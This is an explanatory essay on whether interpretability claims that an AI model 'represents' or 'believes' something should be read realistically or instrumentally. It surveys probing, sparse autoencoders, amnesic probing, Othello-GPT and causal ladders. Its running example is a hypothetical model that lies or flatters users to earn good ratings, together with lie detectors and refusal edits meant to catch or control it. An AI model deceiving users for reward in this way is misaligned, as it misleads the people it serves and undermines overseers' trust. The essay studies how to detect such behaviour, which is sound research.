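# Realism and instrumentalism about the internal representations of AI models

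## What realists and instrumentalists claim about a model's inner states

Realism and instrumentalism are two views about what researchers are committed to when they say that an AI model represents, believes or wants something. People who work in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained neural networks, routinely say that a network represents the board of a game, holds a sentence to be false or pursues a goal. Realists hold that such a statement is true only if the network has that state, regardless of who describes it. Instrumentalists hold that the statement is justified by how well it helps people predict, explain or control the network, and that making it does not further commit researchers to the existence of a hidden state. The dispute is older than AI. Philosophers of science had it about atoms and philosophers of mind had it about human beliefs, and most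 of the arguments now used about networks come from those two debates.

### Three questions inside one claim

Building a lie detector for language models requires claims of the form *the model believes this statement is false but asserts it*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that lying, on the usual philosophical account, requires the liar to have a belief. A false output alone does not establish that a model lied, since jokes, fiction, role play and error also produce false sentences.

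The claim raises separate questions about vehicle, content and attitude. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the representation, such as a particular pattern in the network's internal numbers, and the question is whether such a state exists and where. The *content* is what the state is about, which determines what would make it correct or incorrect. A state that seems to track falsehood might instead track whether sentences like the one the model is processing are common in people's writing, which often goes along with truth. The *attitude* is the role the content plays in the system. A model might process the content *this statement is false* as something it believes, as something a character in a story believes, or as something assumed for the sake of argument.

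A researcher can be a realist about one of these and not about another. If changing one pattern in the network reliably flips the model's answers, it is natural to be a realist about that pattern but still regard "false" as a convenient label for whatever it tracks. Goldstein and Levinstein go further towards realism. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes them as holding that language models do have internal states that meet the main conditions for representation, but that it is debatable whether those states amount to beliefs, partly because the outputs shift so much from prompt to prompt. Williams and colleagues lean towards instrumentalism about vehicles. They think any division of a network into parts should be judged by how useful it is for causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they reject the search for one true decomposition. A researcher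 can also be a realist about the belief while denying that any particular part of the network carries it. In much of his work on belief, Daniel Dennett tries to make this position seem less odd than it first sounds.

### The working vocabulary

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The *activations*, which are the numbers each layer computes, change with the input. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record all the activations, but they come without labels.

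A *probe* is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. To build one for falsehood, they run the model on sentences known to be true or false, record the activation vector **a** at one layer, and fit a vector **w** and an offset *b* so that **w**·**a** + *b* is positive for false sentences and negative for true ones. Then they test the probe on new sentences. If it still works, **w** marks a direction in activation space (the space with one axis for each number in **a**) along which false sentences differ from true ones.

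Researchers call a direction like this a *feature* when they treat it as a unit of meaning. This is confusing because they also use the word for the property of the input, such as "positive sentiment" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Williams and colleagues say this usage switches between vehicle (the direction) and content (the property it represents). They also describe the superposition hypothesis, on which a layer can hold more features than it has neurons because the features lie along directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

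With a probe, the researcher decides in advance which property to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that proposes features without such a list. It takes an activation vector **a**, computes a longer list of numbers **z**, and tries to rebuild **a** from **z**. In the standard version, training minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|

where **â** is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the price of using many entries of **z** at once. The second term pushes most entries to zero, so that each activation comes out as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. These directions have no names. Researchers look at the texts on which a given entry is large and work out a label afterwards, as Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, a blog post, explains. So the autoencoder supplies candidate vehicles, and people supply the contents.

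An *intervention* is an edit to an input, an activation or a weight that researchers make to see what changes downstream. In May 2024, for example, Anthropic built Golden Gate Claude by turning up the model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its answers kept turning to the bridge whatever the user had asked. The demonstration provides a good deal of evidence about a vehicle, some about its content, and almost none about attitude.

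A *structural causal model* makes the idea of an intervention precise. It is a set of variables with an equation for each one, which fixes its value from the variables that directly cause it. Let *x* be a sentence that a user asks about, *r* an instruction to be honest or to deceive, *b* and *c* two internal states, and *y* the answer:

*b* = *f*(*x*)
*c* = *g*(*x*)
*y* = *h*(*b*, *r*)

An intervention on *b* deletes the equation *b* = *f*(*x*), sets *b* to a fixed value, and leaves the other equations alone. The answer then follows from *h*. The state *c* may depend on the sentence exactly as *b* does, so a probe can read falsehood from either of them, but setting *c* to a new value does not change the answer, because *c* does not appear in the equation for *y*. A neural network is also a structural causal model, with an enormous number of variables. Interpretability researchers usually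 want a much smaller one, like the one above, and they use the term *causal abstraction* when there is a mapping under which the small model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

### Beliefs as parts of the machinery

Jerry Fodor gave the most demanding account of what a belief is. He reasons, on behalf of the modern cognitive psychologist, that to think Marvin is melancholy, one must stand in some relation to a representation whose content is that Marvin is melancholy. The relation determines which attitude one has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, each attitude corresponds to a "characteristic computational/functional role" of a mental sentence. For example, believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain involve the same mental sentence in different roles.

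This is a form of *representationalism*, the view that having a belief or desire means having an internal state with the right content and causal role. A representationalist about AI models can drop Fodor's assumption that the inner code resembles a language and keep the rest of his view. The claim about the lying model is then true only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The model must have an internal state, that state must represent the statement as false, and it must play the causal role of a belief while the model says the statement is true.

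Paul Churchland agreed that talk of belief makes a substantive claim about inner workings, but he thought the claim was probably false. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) treats folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as an empirical theory with rough laws, such as that anyone who fears that *p* wants *p* to be false. An empirical theory can be wrong, and Churchland thought this one had a poor record because it explains little about sleep, mental illness, memory or how infants learn before they have language, and has hardly improved since Sophocles. He expected a finished neuroscience to replace it.

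In one of his scenarios, the real state of a brain is a figure in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sincerely asserted sentence is only a one-dimensional projection of it. The sentence carries some information about the state but has the wrong structure to describe it properly. This is easy to imagine for language models, because the state of a network at one layer is a point in a space that often has thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe for falsehood projects that point onto a single line.

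Churchland also warns against defining belief by what it does. He imagines an alchemist who responds to modern chemistry by claiming that "ensouled by mercury" was always the name of a functional state, the disposition to reflect light, liquefy under heat, and so on. This move would protect alchemy, or any other bad theory, from refutation. Someone is open to the same charge if they list the dispositions typical of belief, find them in a chatbot and consider the matter closed. Churchland's positive case is weaker, since it rests on a forecast about neuroscience. Any claim about whether interpretability will one day replace "the model believes" with something better is also a forecast, and Goedecke is right that nobody knows what the dominant theory will be in a year or two.

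### A pattern without a matching part

In Dennett's alternative, we predict a system's behaviour by taking the *intentional stance* towards it. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this to each other constantly and successfully, without looking inside anyone's head. Readers often classify Dennett as an instrumentalist, partly because he used the word for his own view. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard this as "a tactical error", and by then maintained that he had always been a realist of some sort. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which he sketches an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no such things as beliefs, only a practically indispensable way of talking.

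In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends what he calls "mild realism". He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that no one will find by cutting the object open, but it belongs in physics because it helps to represent real forces. Other abstract points are just as well defined but useless, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock Dennett has ever lost, which is his own example.

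Dennett illustrated what makes a pattern real with six frames of dots. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, made by a program that printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to form five black bars. He then added varying amounts of random noise, so that the bars are almost perfect in one frame and impossible to see in another. Sending any frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a frame with little noise can be sent with a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

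By this criterion, pattern is a matter of degree. If noise flips a quarter of the dots at random, the best code for recording which ones flipped needs about 0.81 bits per dot by Shannon's formula, or about 730 bits for the frame. That is still fewer than the 900 bits needed to list every dot. If noise flips half the dots, the code saves nothing, so there is no longer a pattern.

The bars so far came from an orderly process with noise added. According to Dennett, Fodor would want belief to work this way, with a clean structure in the head that everyday psychology detects through noise. Dennett then made much the same bars by starting with blurred ones and sharpening them. He scattered black dots around five centres, most densely near the middle of each, so that no bar had an edge. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random and gave every dot inside it the majority colour, which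 produced edges. Nothing in this process corresponds to "ten black, ten white", yet describing the result as bars with noise compresses the data and predicts the next dot better than chance.

Applied to AI, the example means that "the model believes this statement is false" could compactly and reliably summarize how a model behaves over thousands of conversations, even if no direction or circuit inside it stands for that belief. Many small effects, none of them about the statement, could add up to the pattern. Dennett grants that a close look can tell his two processes apart, because the scattered dots more often leave an edge one dot out of place. Which kind of process runs in a given network is therefore an empirical question, but he denies that the reality of the pattern depends on the answer.

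He also argues that such patterns have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the sign's meaning affects the size of the crowd more than changing its typeface does. In his view, if varying a pattern changes what happens, the pattern is a cause, even if it can be described only in terms of beliefs.

His other example is closer to the situation in interpretability. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule, and one could in principle build a computer in it out of moving clusters of cells. Such a computer, on the order of ten trillion cells in size, could be programmed to play chess. An observer who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. The same observer can predict most of what matters, with far less work and some risk of error, by asking what a good chess player would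 do next. A language model stored on a disk is as open to inspection as that grid, but full access to its numbers does not by itself make a description in terms of belief false or redundant.

The most common objection is that the criterion is too easy to meet. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, finds the notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate to support realism, and objects that Dennett avoids saying how the level of beliefs relates to the physical levels beneath it. The objection has force for AI because almost any regular behaviour can be compressed somehow, including behaviour that nobody would attribute to belief, such as a chatbot's habit of opening with a compliment. Further argument is therefore needed to show that a compressible pattern is a pattern of belief.

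### Two good interpretations of one system

Donald Davidson, like Dennett, was an *interpretationist*. Both held that having a belief or desire means being a system that an interpreter can describe well, as a whole, by attributing that belief or desire to it. Davidson's interpreter assigns beliefs and meanings together, so that the speaker comes out largely consistent and largely right about the world. Several assignments may do this equally well, but that did not worry Davidson. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature different numbers without making it any less real.

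Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because two interpretations, unlike two thermometers, can lead to opposite predictions. He imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who broadly agree about a woman's beliefs but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Suppose that over the years each gets some such predictions right and others wrong, and neither can learn anything from the errors that would improve the theory. Dennett holds that no deeper fact then makes one of them right about what she really believes. He still thinks an interpretation is wrong if it needs increasingly strange excuses for its errors.

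Suppose Brown and Jones are auditing a chatbot. Brown says the model knows its answer is false and is flattering the user, while Jones says it is playing a character who is sincerely mistaken. Davidson would expect either that the two accounts are translations of each other or that one of them will fail. Dennett allows that both may last, even if Brown and Jones disagree about what the model will do when a user begs for the truth. His realism is mild in that he thinks the patterns exist regardless of who describes them, but leaves the choice between two equally good ones to the observer.

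Richard Rorty went further, and Dennett places him at "milder-than-mild irrealism", the view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. On that view, everyday psychology might seem to succeed only because people encourage each other in a shared game. Dennett replies that we often do explain success by correspondence. A sailor does better off the coast of Maine with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart represents the coast. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but none of them has got rich by betting on them. Dennett's reply suggests a usable check on talk of chatbots' beliefs, which users and researchers certainly encourage in each other. People could write down predictions about conversations they have not seen, then count how many were correct.

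### Positions from the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science ask more generally what a theory's success justifies people in believing about things they cannot observe. *Scientific realists* hold that successful, mature theories are approximately true, including their claims about electrons and genes. Their best-known argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. Realists can make the same argument about a network. Researchers fit a direction for falsehood on sentences about cities, push activations along it, and find that the model now rejects true sentences about chemistry. That would be a strange coincidence if the direction had nothing to do with falsehood.

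Larry Laudan replied to the argument from miracles in 1981 by listing theories that succeeded for a time but turned out false, such as the caloric and ether theories. His objection is stronger in interpretability, a young field whose theories have had little time to fail. The argument also supports realism only to the extent that researchers have excluded rival explanations. For example, the edit would work about as well if the direction tracked what most people would deny.

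Bas van Fraassen developed an anti-realist alternative, *constructive empiricism*, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A constructive empiricist reads theories literally, so a theory about electrons is about electrons, but holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that its claims about observable things are true. This standard is demanding because it covers everything observable that ever happens, including what no one has yet looked at. For example, a label for a model's feature is not empirically adequate if it fits the test prompts but fails on the prompts users send next month.

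Neural networks fit van Fraassen's scheme awkwardly. He drew the line between observable and unobservable at what people can perceive unaided, whereas every activation in a network can be recorded in a log file. The log doesn't show what the activations represent, however. A constructive empiricist could accept "this direction represents falsehood" as a way of fitting the recorded activations and outputs, and stay agnostic on whether the direction is really about falsehood. This view has more difficulty with claims about edits that nobody will ever make, because van Fraassen was sceptical of objective facts about what would have happened.

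*Pragmatists* doubt that there is anything left to be agnostic about. Charles Peirce proposed in 1878 that our idea of a thing is our idea of its conceivable practical effects. If two descriptions of a network would lead to the same expectations and actions in every case, a pragmatist considers them the same view in different words. Pragmatists call a statement true if it holds up under inquiry, whereas older instrumentalists denied that theoretical statements are true or false at all. Goedecke could be speaking as a pragmatist when he writes that a pattern of activations exists only insofar as it is a useful predictive tool. In a footnote he offers a version for realists, on which only usefulness can make us confident that the pattern tracks something real. Both versions lead to the same rule, which is to distrust a feature until someone has increased or decreased its activation and observed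 the effect.

*Structural realism* is an attempt to keep Putnam's argument and answer Laudan's. John Worrall pointed out in 1989 that Fresnel's equations for light survived into Maxwell's theory, although Fresnel's ether did not. He concluded that we can know the relations that a successful description preserves, but not a unique set of entities underneath. A structural realist about a language model might trust the finding that its states for "false" and "true" are opposed and interact with negation in the right way, without trusting that any particular direction *is* the concept of falsehood. This view also suggests a way to interpret cases in which several sets of features fit the data equally well. Max Newman raised the standard objection in 1928. If the claim is only that *some* relations of a given form hold among the hidden things, then any collection with enough members satisfies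 it. Structural realists therefore have to say which relations they mean, and for networks the natural candidates are causal ones.

### Whether the difference matters in a given case

Realists and instrumentalists may still run the same experiments and make the same decisions. To see whether their disagreement matters for a particular claim about a network, it is useful to compare what each position would lead someone to predict, accept as evidence, or do. Suppose a developer's model behaves as if it lies. It denies things that it gets right in other settings, mainly when telling the truth would lose it a good rating.

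| Position | Prediction | Evidence that would count | What an adherent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Some internal state carries "this is false" during the denial | Finding the state and changing the denial by editing it | Withdraw the word "lie" if a thorough search finds no such state |
| Interpretationism, including mild realism | The description "it is lying" will go on predicting new cases | Success on unseen conversations | Keep the word, whatever the search finds, while the predictions hold |
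| Eliminativism | Belief will match nothing tidy in a mature account of the network | A better theory in other terms | Look for that theory and treat "lie" as a stopgap |
| Constructive empiricism | None beyond the fit with what people can record | Records of activations and outputs | Use the description and suspend judgement on the hidden content |
| Structural realism | Certain relations between states will survive a change of features | Agreement between separately trained feature sets | Rely on the relations and distrust the label on any one feature |

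In many cases the test doesn't distinguish the positions. If a probe finds the state, editing it changes the answers, and the predictions hold on new conversations, then everyone in the table has a reason to use the lie detector, even if they still disagree about whether the belief is "really there". The positions diverge when the behavioral and internal evidence conflict, most clearly when a model keeps behaving like a liar after researchers have searched its activations competently and found nothing. Representationalists would say that the model is unreliable but not lying. Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner place close to interpretationism, think that the way we ordinarily describe what a model does already justifies attributing beliefs and intentions to it, even without mechanistic evidence. They would conclude from the empty search that the lie detector is checking the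 wrong place.

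## From readable activations to states the model uses

Most evidence that a network represents something begins with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. Probes take little compute to train and succeed very often. They succeed even on networks that have learned nothing, so researchers have had to work out what a success shows.

### How a probing study works

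Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model registers that a film review is favourable. They collect a thousand reviews that people have marked as positive or negative and run the model on each one. At a given layer the model computes a vector for every word, so the researchers average these into a single vector **a** per review. They set a tenth of the reviews aside and fit a classifier on the rest. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives the probability that a review is positive as

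*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*))

Fitting means choosing **w** and *b* so that these probabilities match the marks. The researchers then score the probe on the reviews they set aside. They repeat the fitting and scoring until each tenth of the reviews has served once as the test set, and they do this at each layer.

Testing on held-out reviews shows whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples. The score also needs a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model recognises names, using data in which a classifier that gives every word the most common label is right 86% of the time. A probe that scores 91% on that data improves little on the baseline.

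Suppose the sentiment probe scores 92% where guessing would score 50%. According to *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, a result like this shows only that sentiment is linearly decodable from that layer. This means that a linear classifier can predict the label on reviews of this kind from the layer's activations. The score doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the same direction, or how much the probe itself contributed to the classification. The network computes its activations from the text, so any information the probe finds in them was already in the text in some form, and a powerful enough classifier could have extracted it without the network.

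### Random labels and random networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard task in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a nonsense version of the task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its score on the real task minus its score on the nonsense version.

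A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed the real score, at 97.2%, but lowered the random one to 80.6%. Dropout, which most researchers then used to limit their probes' complexity, did not reliably help.

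Selectivity also showed an effect of training that was barely visible in accuracy. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 points on the second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. The probes on ELMo could rely less on word identity, so more of their success must have come from what ELMo had computed about the words in context.

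The larger probes also tended to mislabel "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", a mistake the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes combined separate cues for plurals and proper nouns. If so, the probes constructed the category from those cues rather than finding it in the model's representations.

Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the random-label task. It argues that the best strategy for that task is therefore pure memorisation, and that the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that scores on random labels fell substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained model with a random one. The random-label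 score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not cleanly remove the probe's contribution.

Researchers have kept the method anyway, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents it as a baseline. The better recent versions fit the control to the shortcut that worries the experimenters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, a probe reads hidden states from a model's written reasoning and predicts which ones lead to success. The probe could score well just by detecting each state's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

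Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, kept the real labels and randomised the network. They gave BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

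This network had never been trained on English. The probe probably worked because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a sentence with "dreadful" produces different activations from one with "delightful". The probe can then learn which words go with bad reviews. Other methods have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders, for example, can also find features that look meaningful in random networks.

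Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. They probe the trained network, then probe *B* copies of it with fresh random weights, and count the number *k* of copies that score at least as well. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained network beats every copy. On a thousand review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none passed this test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

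The sentiment result shows that a probe can beat guessing by a wide margin without giving any reason to credit the network's training. It does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because a test with only twenty random copies is insensitive, and the gap between BERT and those copies was widening in the later layers. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random weights "a very low bar", but many published probes were never tested against it.

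### Removing what the probe found

Beating a random network shows that training put the information there, or at least made it easier to read. Elazar and colleagues asked whether the network then does anything with it. Their method, *amnesic probing*, deletes the information and checks whether the network gets worse at its job. If a probe reads a property along a direction **w** of length 1, the edit is

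**a**′ = **a** − (**w**·**a**)**w**

The new vector has no component along **w**, so the original probe can no longer detect the property. A newly trained probe can often detect it along another direction, and the procedure then removes that direction too. It stops when no linear probe is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so the measure of damage is how often it still finds the right word. Deleting anything might hurt, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. These are their results for BERT's last layer, in per cent:

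| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Hidden words right, before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 (31.8) | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 90.7 (86.1) | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 (59.3) | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 (11.4) | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

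Probes detect a word's part of speech about as well as they detect whether it starts a phrase. But removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by nearly 24 points, while removing phrase-start information lowered it by less than one. Without part of speech, BERT also made the kind of errors one would expect, putting content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Its accuracy on words like "the" and "a" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. When Elazar and colleagues restored the correct part of speech and retrained the output layer, performance recovered completely, which suggests that the edit had not destroyed much else.

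The last row shows why the random control in the final column matters. Erasing grammatical relations meant deleting so many directions that deleting as many random ones did exactly as much harm. The large drop in that row is therefore no evidence either way about whether the model uses grammatical relations.

A small effect is also hard to interpret. BERT may have stopped using phrase boundaries before the last layer, since removing them from the middle layers did more damage. The edit also deletes only what a linear probe can read. In runs where BERT could see the words, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers and then probed later layers for it. Accuracy was only about 6 to 13 points below normal, because those layers had rebuilt most of the information from what was left. So amnesic probing can show that a network relies on certain directions, but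 not that it doesn't use the property.

### A board inside a game-playing network

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers went from reading a model's state to editing it. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on some 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or a board, and learned to predict the next square. Almost all of its predictions were legal moves.

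Li and colleagues then probed its activations for the state of each square, with the labels *black*, *white* and *empty*. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, while the same probes on an untrained copy of the network misclassified about 26%. Méloux and colleagues later called for this kind of comparison.

In the editing experiment, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations, layer by layer, until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors by that standard without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, which is important because the network cannot have memorised what to do on them.

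Since the successful probes had hidden layers, a critic could still cite Hewitt and Liang's results to argue that the probes had computed the board state themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that worry by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move (*mine*) or to the opponent (*theirs*). With these labels, linear probes were right on more than 99% of squares in the later layers.

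A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *s* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when *st* = 1. Suppose the activations carry *s* and *t* along two separate directions. A linear probe can compute only sums of the form α*s* + β*t* + γ. The sums for the two cases where the disc is black, (*s*, *t*) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2γ, and so do the sums for the two cases where it is white, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So no choice of α, β and γ makes the sum positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product *st*, and the 2022 probes computed it themselves.

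It makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves to represent pieces as *mine* and *theirs*, because the rules are the same for whoever is playing. Researchers naturally thought in terms of black and white. Their first linear probes failed because they tested for a piece's color instead of whether it belonged to the current player, and anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

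A realist can say that the researchers discovered by experiment that the network had its own way of dividing up the board, different from the one they started with. An instrumentalist can reply that the two sets of labels carry the same information once you know whose turn it is, and that the edits by Li and colleagues succeeded with the supposedly wrong set. Within a single position, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning one of "my" discs into one of "theirs", so no single edit can favour either description.

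The case for *mine* and *theirs* is that edits transfer better between turns. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed vector, and the same vector worked on both Black's and White's turns. With colour labels, they would have had to reverse the vector's sign after every move. The new labels give a shorter rule that covers more cases, which is also what Dennett requires of a real pattern, so realists and instrumentalists can both prefer them. The realist's further claim that these are the network's own concepts assumes that the simplest rule for reading and editing reveals what the network distinguishes.

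Later researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. A single unit might respond when a particular square has just been played and certain neighbours are occupied, and then mark those neighbours as flipped. They did not find the compact procedure a programmer would write, which would apply one rule along every line, but they did not rule one out.

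Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, evaluated networks only by their outputs. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board with the same player to move, they allow the same continuations, so a network with a coherent model of the game should treat them alike. It should also distinguish sequences that lead to different boards. A network trained on random games did well on both tests, but one trained on real tournament games did not, although most of its moves were legal.

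Asking whether the network has a board model or a bag of rules is therefore misleading, because it can have both. Local rules can compute a board that the network stores and uses, much as Dennett's second process made bars without being instructed to. The editing experiments support realism about the stored board, at least for the network trained on random games, but they provide no evidence that a single general algorithm keeps it up to date. The difference matters for prediction, since a collection of local rules may fail in unusual positions where a general procedure would not.

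### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped found the modern theory of causation, sorts causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder. Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer questions on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, with the example of a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Let *y* be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let *h* be its internal state at some layer.

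The lowest rung is *association*. Researchers observe the model on many prompts and test whether *h* helps predict refusal, meaning that *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*). A successful probe shows that it does. The layer might still play no part in refusing, because an earlier layer could respond to violent vocabulary and separately cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe reads.

The second rung is *intervention*. Researchers set the state to a chosen value *h*′ and compare *p*(*y* | do(*h* = *h*′)) with the normal rate of refusal. The "do" marks a value the researchers imposed. A clear difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may have the same effect. They also warn against assuming the edit will work on new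 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

The third rung, the *counterfactual*, concerns one particular occasion. Suppose a jailbreak *x*₀ has made the model give harmful instructions. The counterfactual question is whether the model would have refused this same prompt if *h* had been different. Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, change *h*, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard editing experiments carry out only the middle step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

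For raw activations this seems too strict. A network's weights are known, and researchers can repeat a run with the same prompt and random numbers. If they change one vector and leave everything else alone, they find out what the model would have done on that occasion. Méloux and colleagues treat a network together with its inputs as a complete structural causal model, which fits this view. The difficulty returns when the question is about concepts. "Would it have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" doesn't specify a vector. Many different activations might count as recognising harm, and they might lead to different answers. To choose among them, researchers need a justified mapping from the network's states to the concept, which causal abstraction is meant to provide.

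### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish two standards for an explanation. *Ontological faithfulness* requires it to describe the structure that is really there, while *instrumental adequacy* requires only that it serve its purpose, such as prediction or control. An explanation that cites a "deception feature" meets the first standard if the model really represents deception, and the second if the feature reliably does what researchers need it to do. These are the realist's and the instrumentalist's standards, respectively. Joshi and colleagues think that much interpretability research implies that it meets the first standard but demonstrates only that it meets the second.

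Their main example is wrong, however. They cite Elazar and colleagues for the claim that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT, but the figures in that study show that this was one of the largest effects it found. The start of a phrase would have been a better example, since probes can read it easily and removing it at the last layer hardly affects BERT. Their account of adequacy is also loose. They require successful interventions at one point, but elsewhere they illustrate adequacy with a probe that predicts a label. A company may need only the prediction to flag suspicious conversations, but it needs a successful intervention to stop a model from deceiving people.

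Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how far claims in interpretability papers exceed what the papers' methods can support, using 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Each claim received two scores from 1 to 3. The first was the rung that the paper's method can reach, with probing on rung 1 and editing activations on rung 2. The second was the rung that the wording suggests, so "correlates with" counts as 1, "causally affects" as 2, and "encodes", "represents" or "*the* circuit" as 3. The gap is the second score minus the first, or zero if that is negative. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main scoring under human supervision, and seven models then scored every claim again from a fixed prompt.

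In the main scoring, 53.5% of the 185 usable claims had a gap. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of the claims and two rungs for 12.4%, typically where authors reported a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. The average rate was highest in papers that look for circuits (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%).

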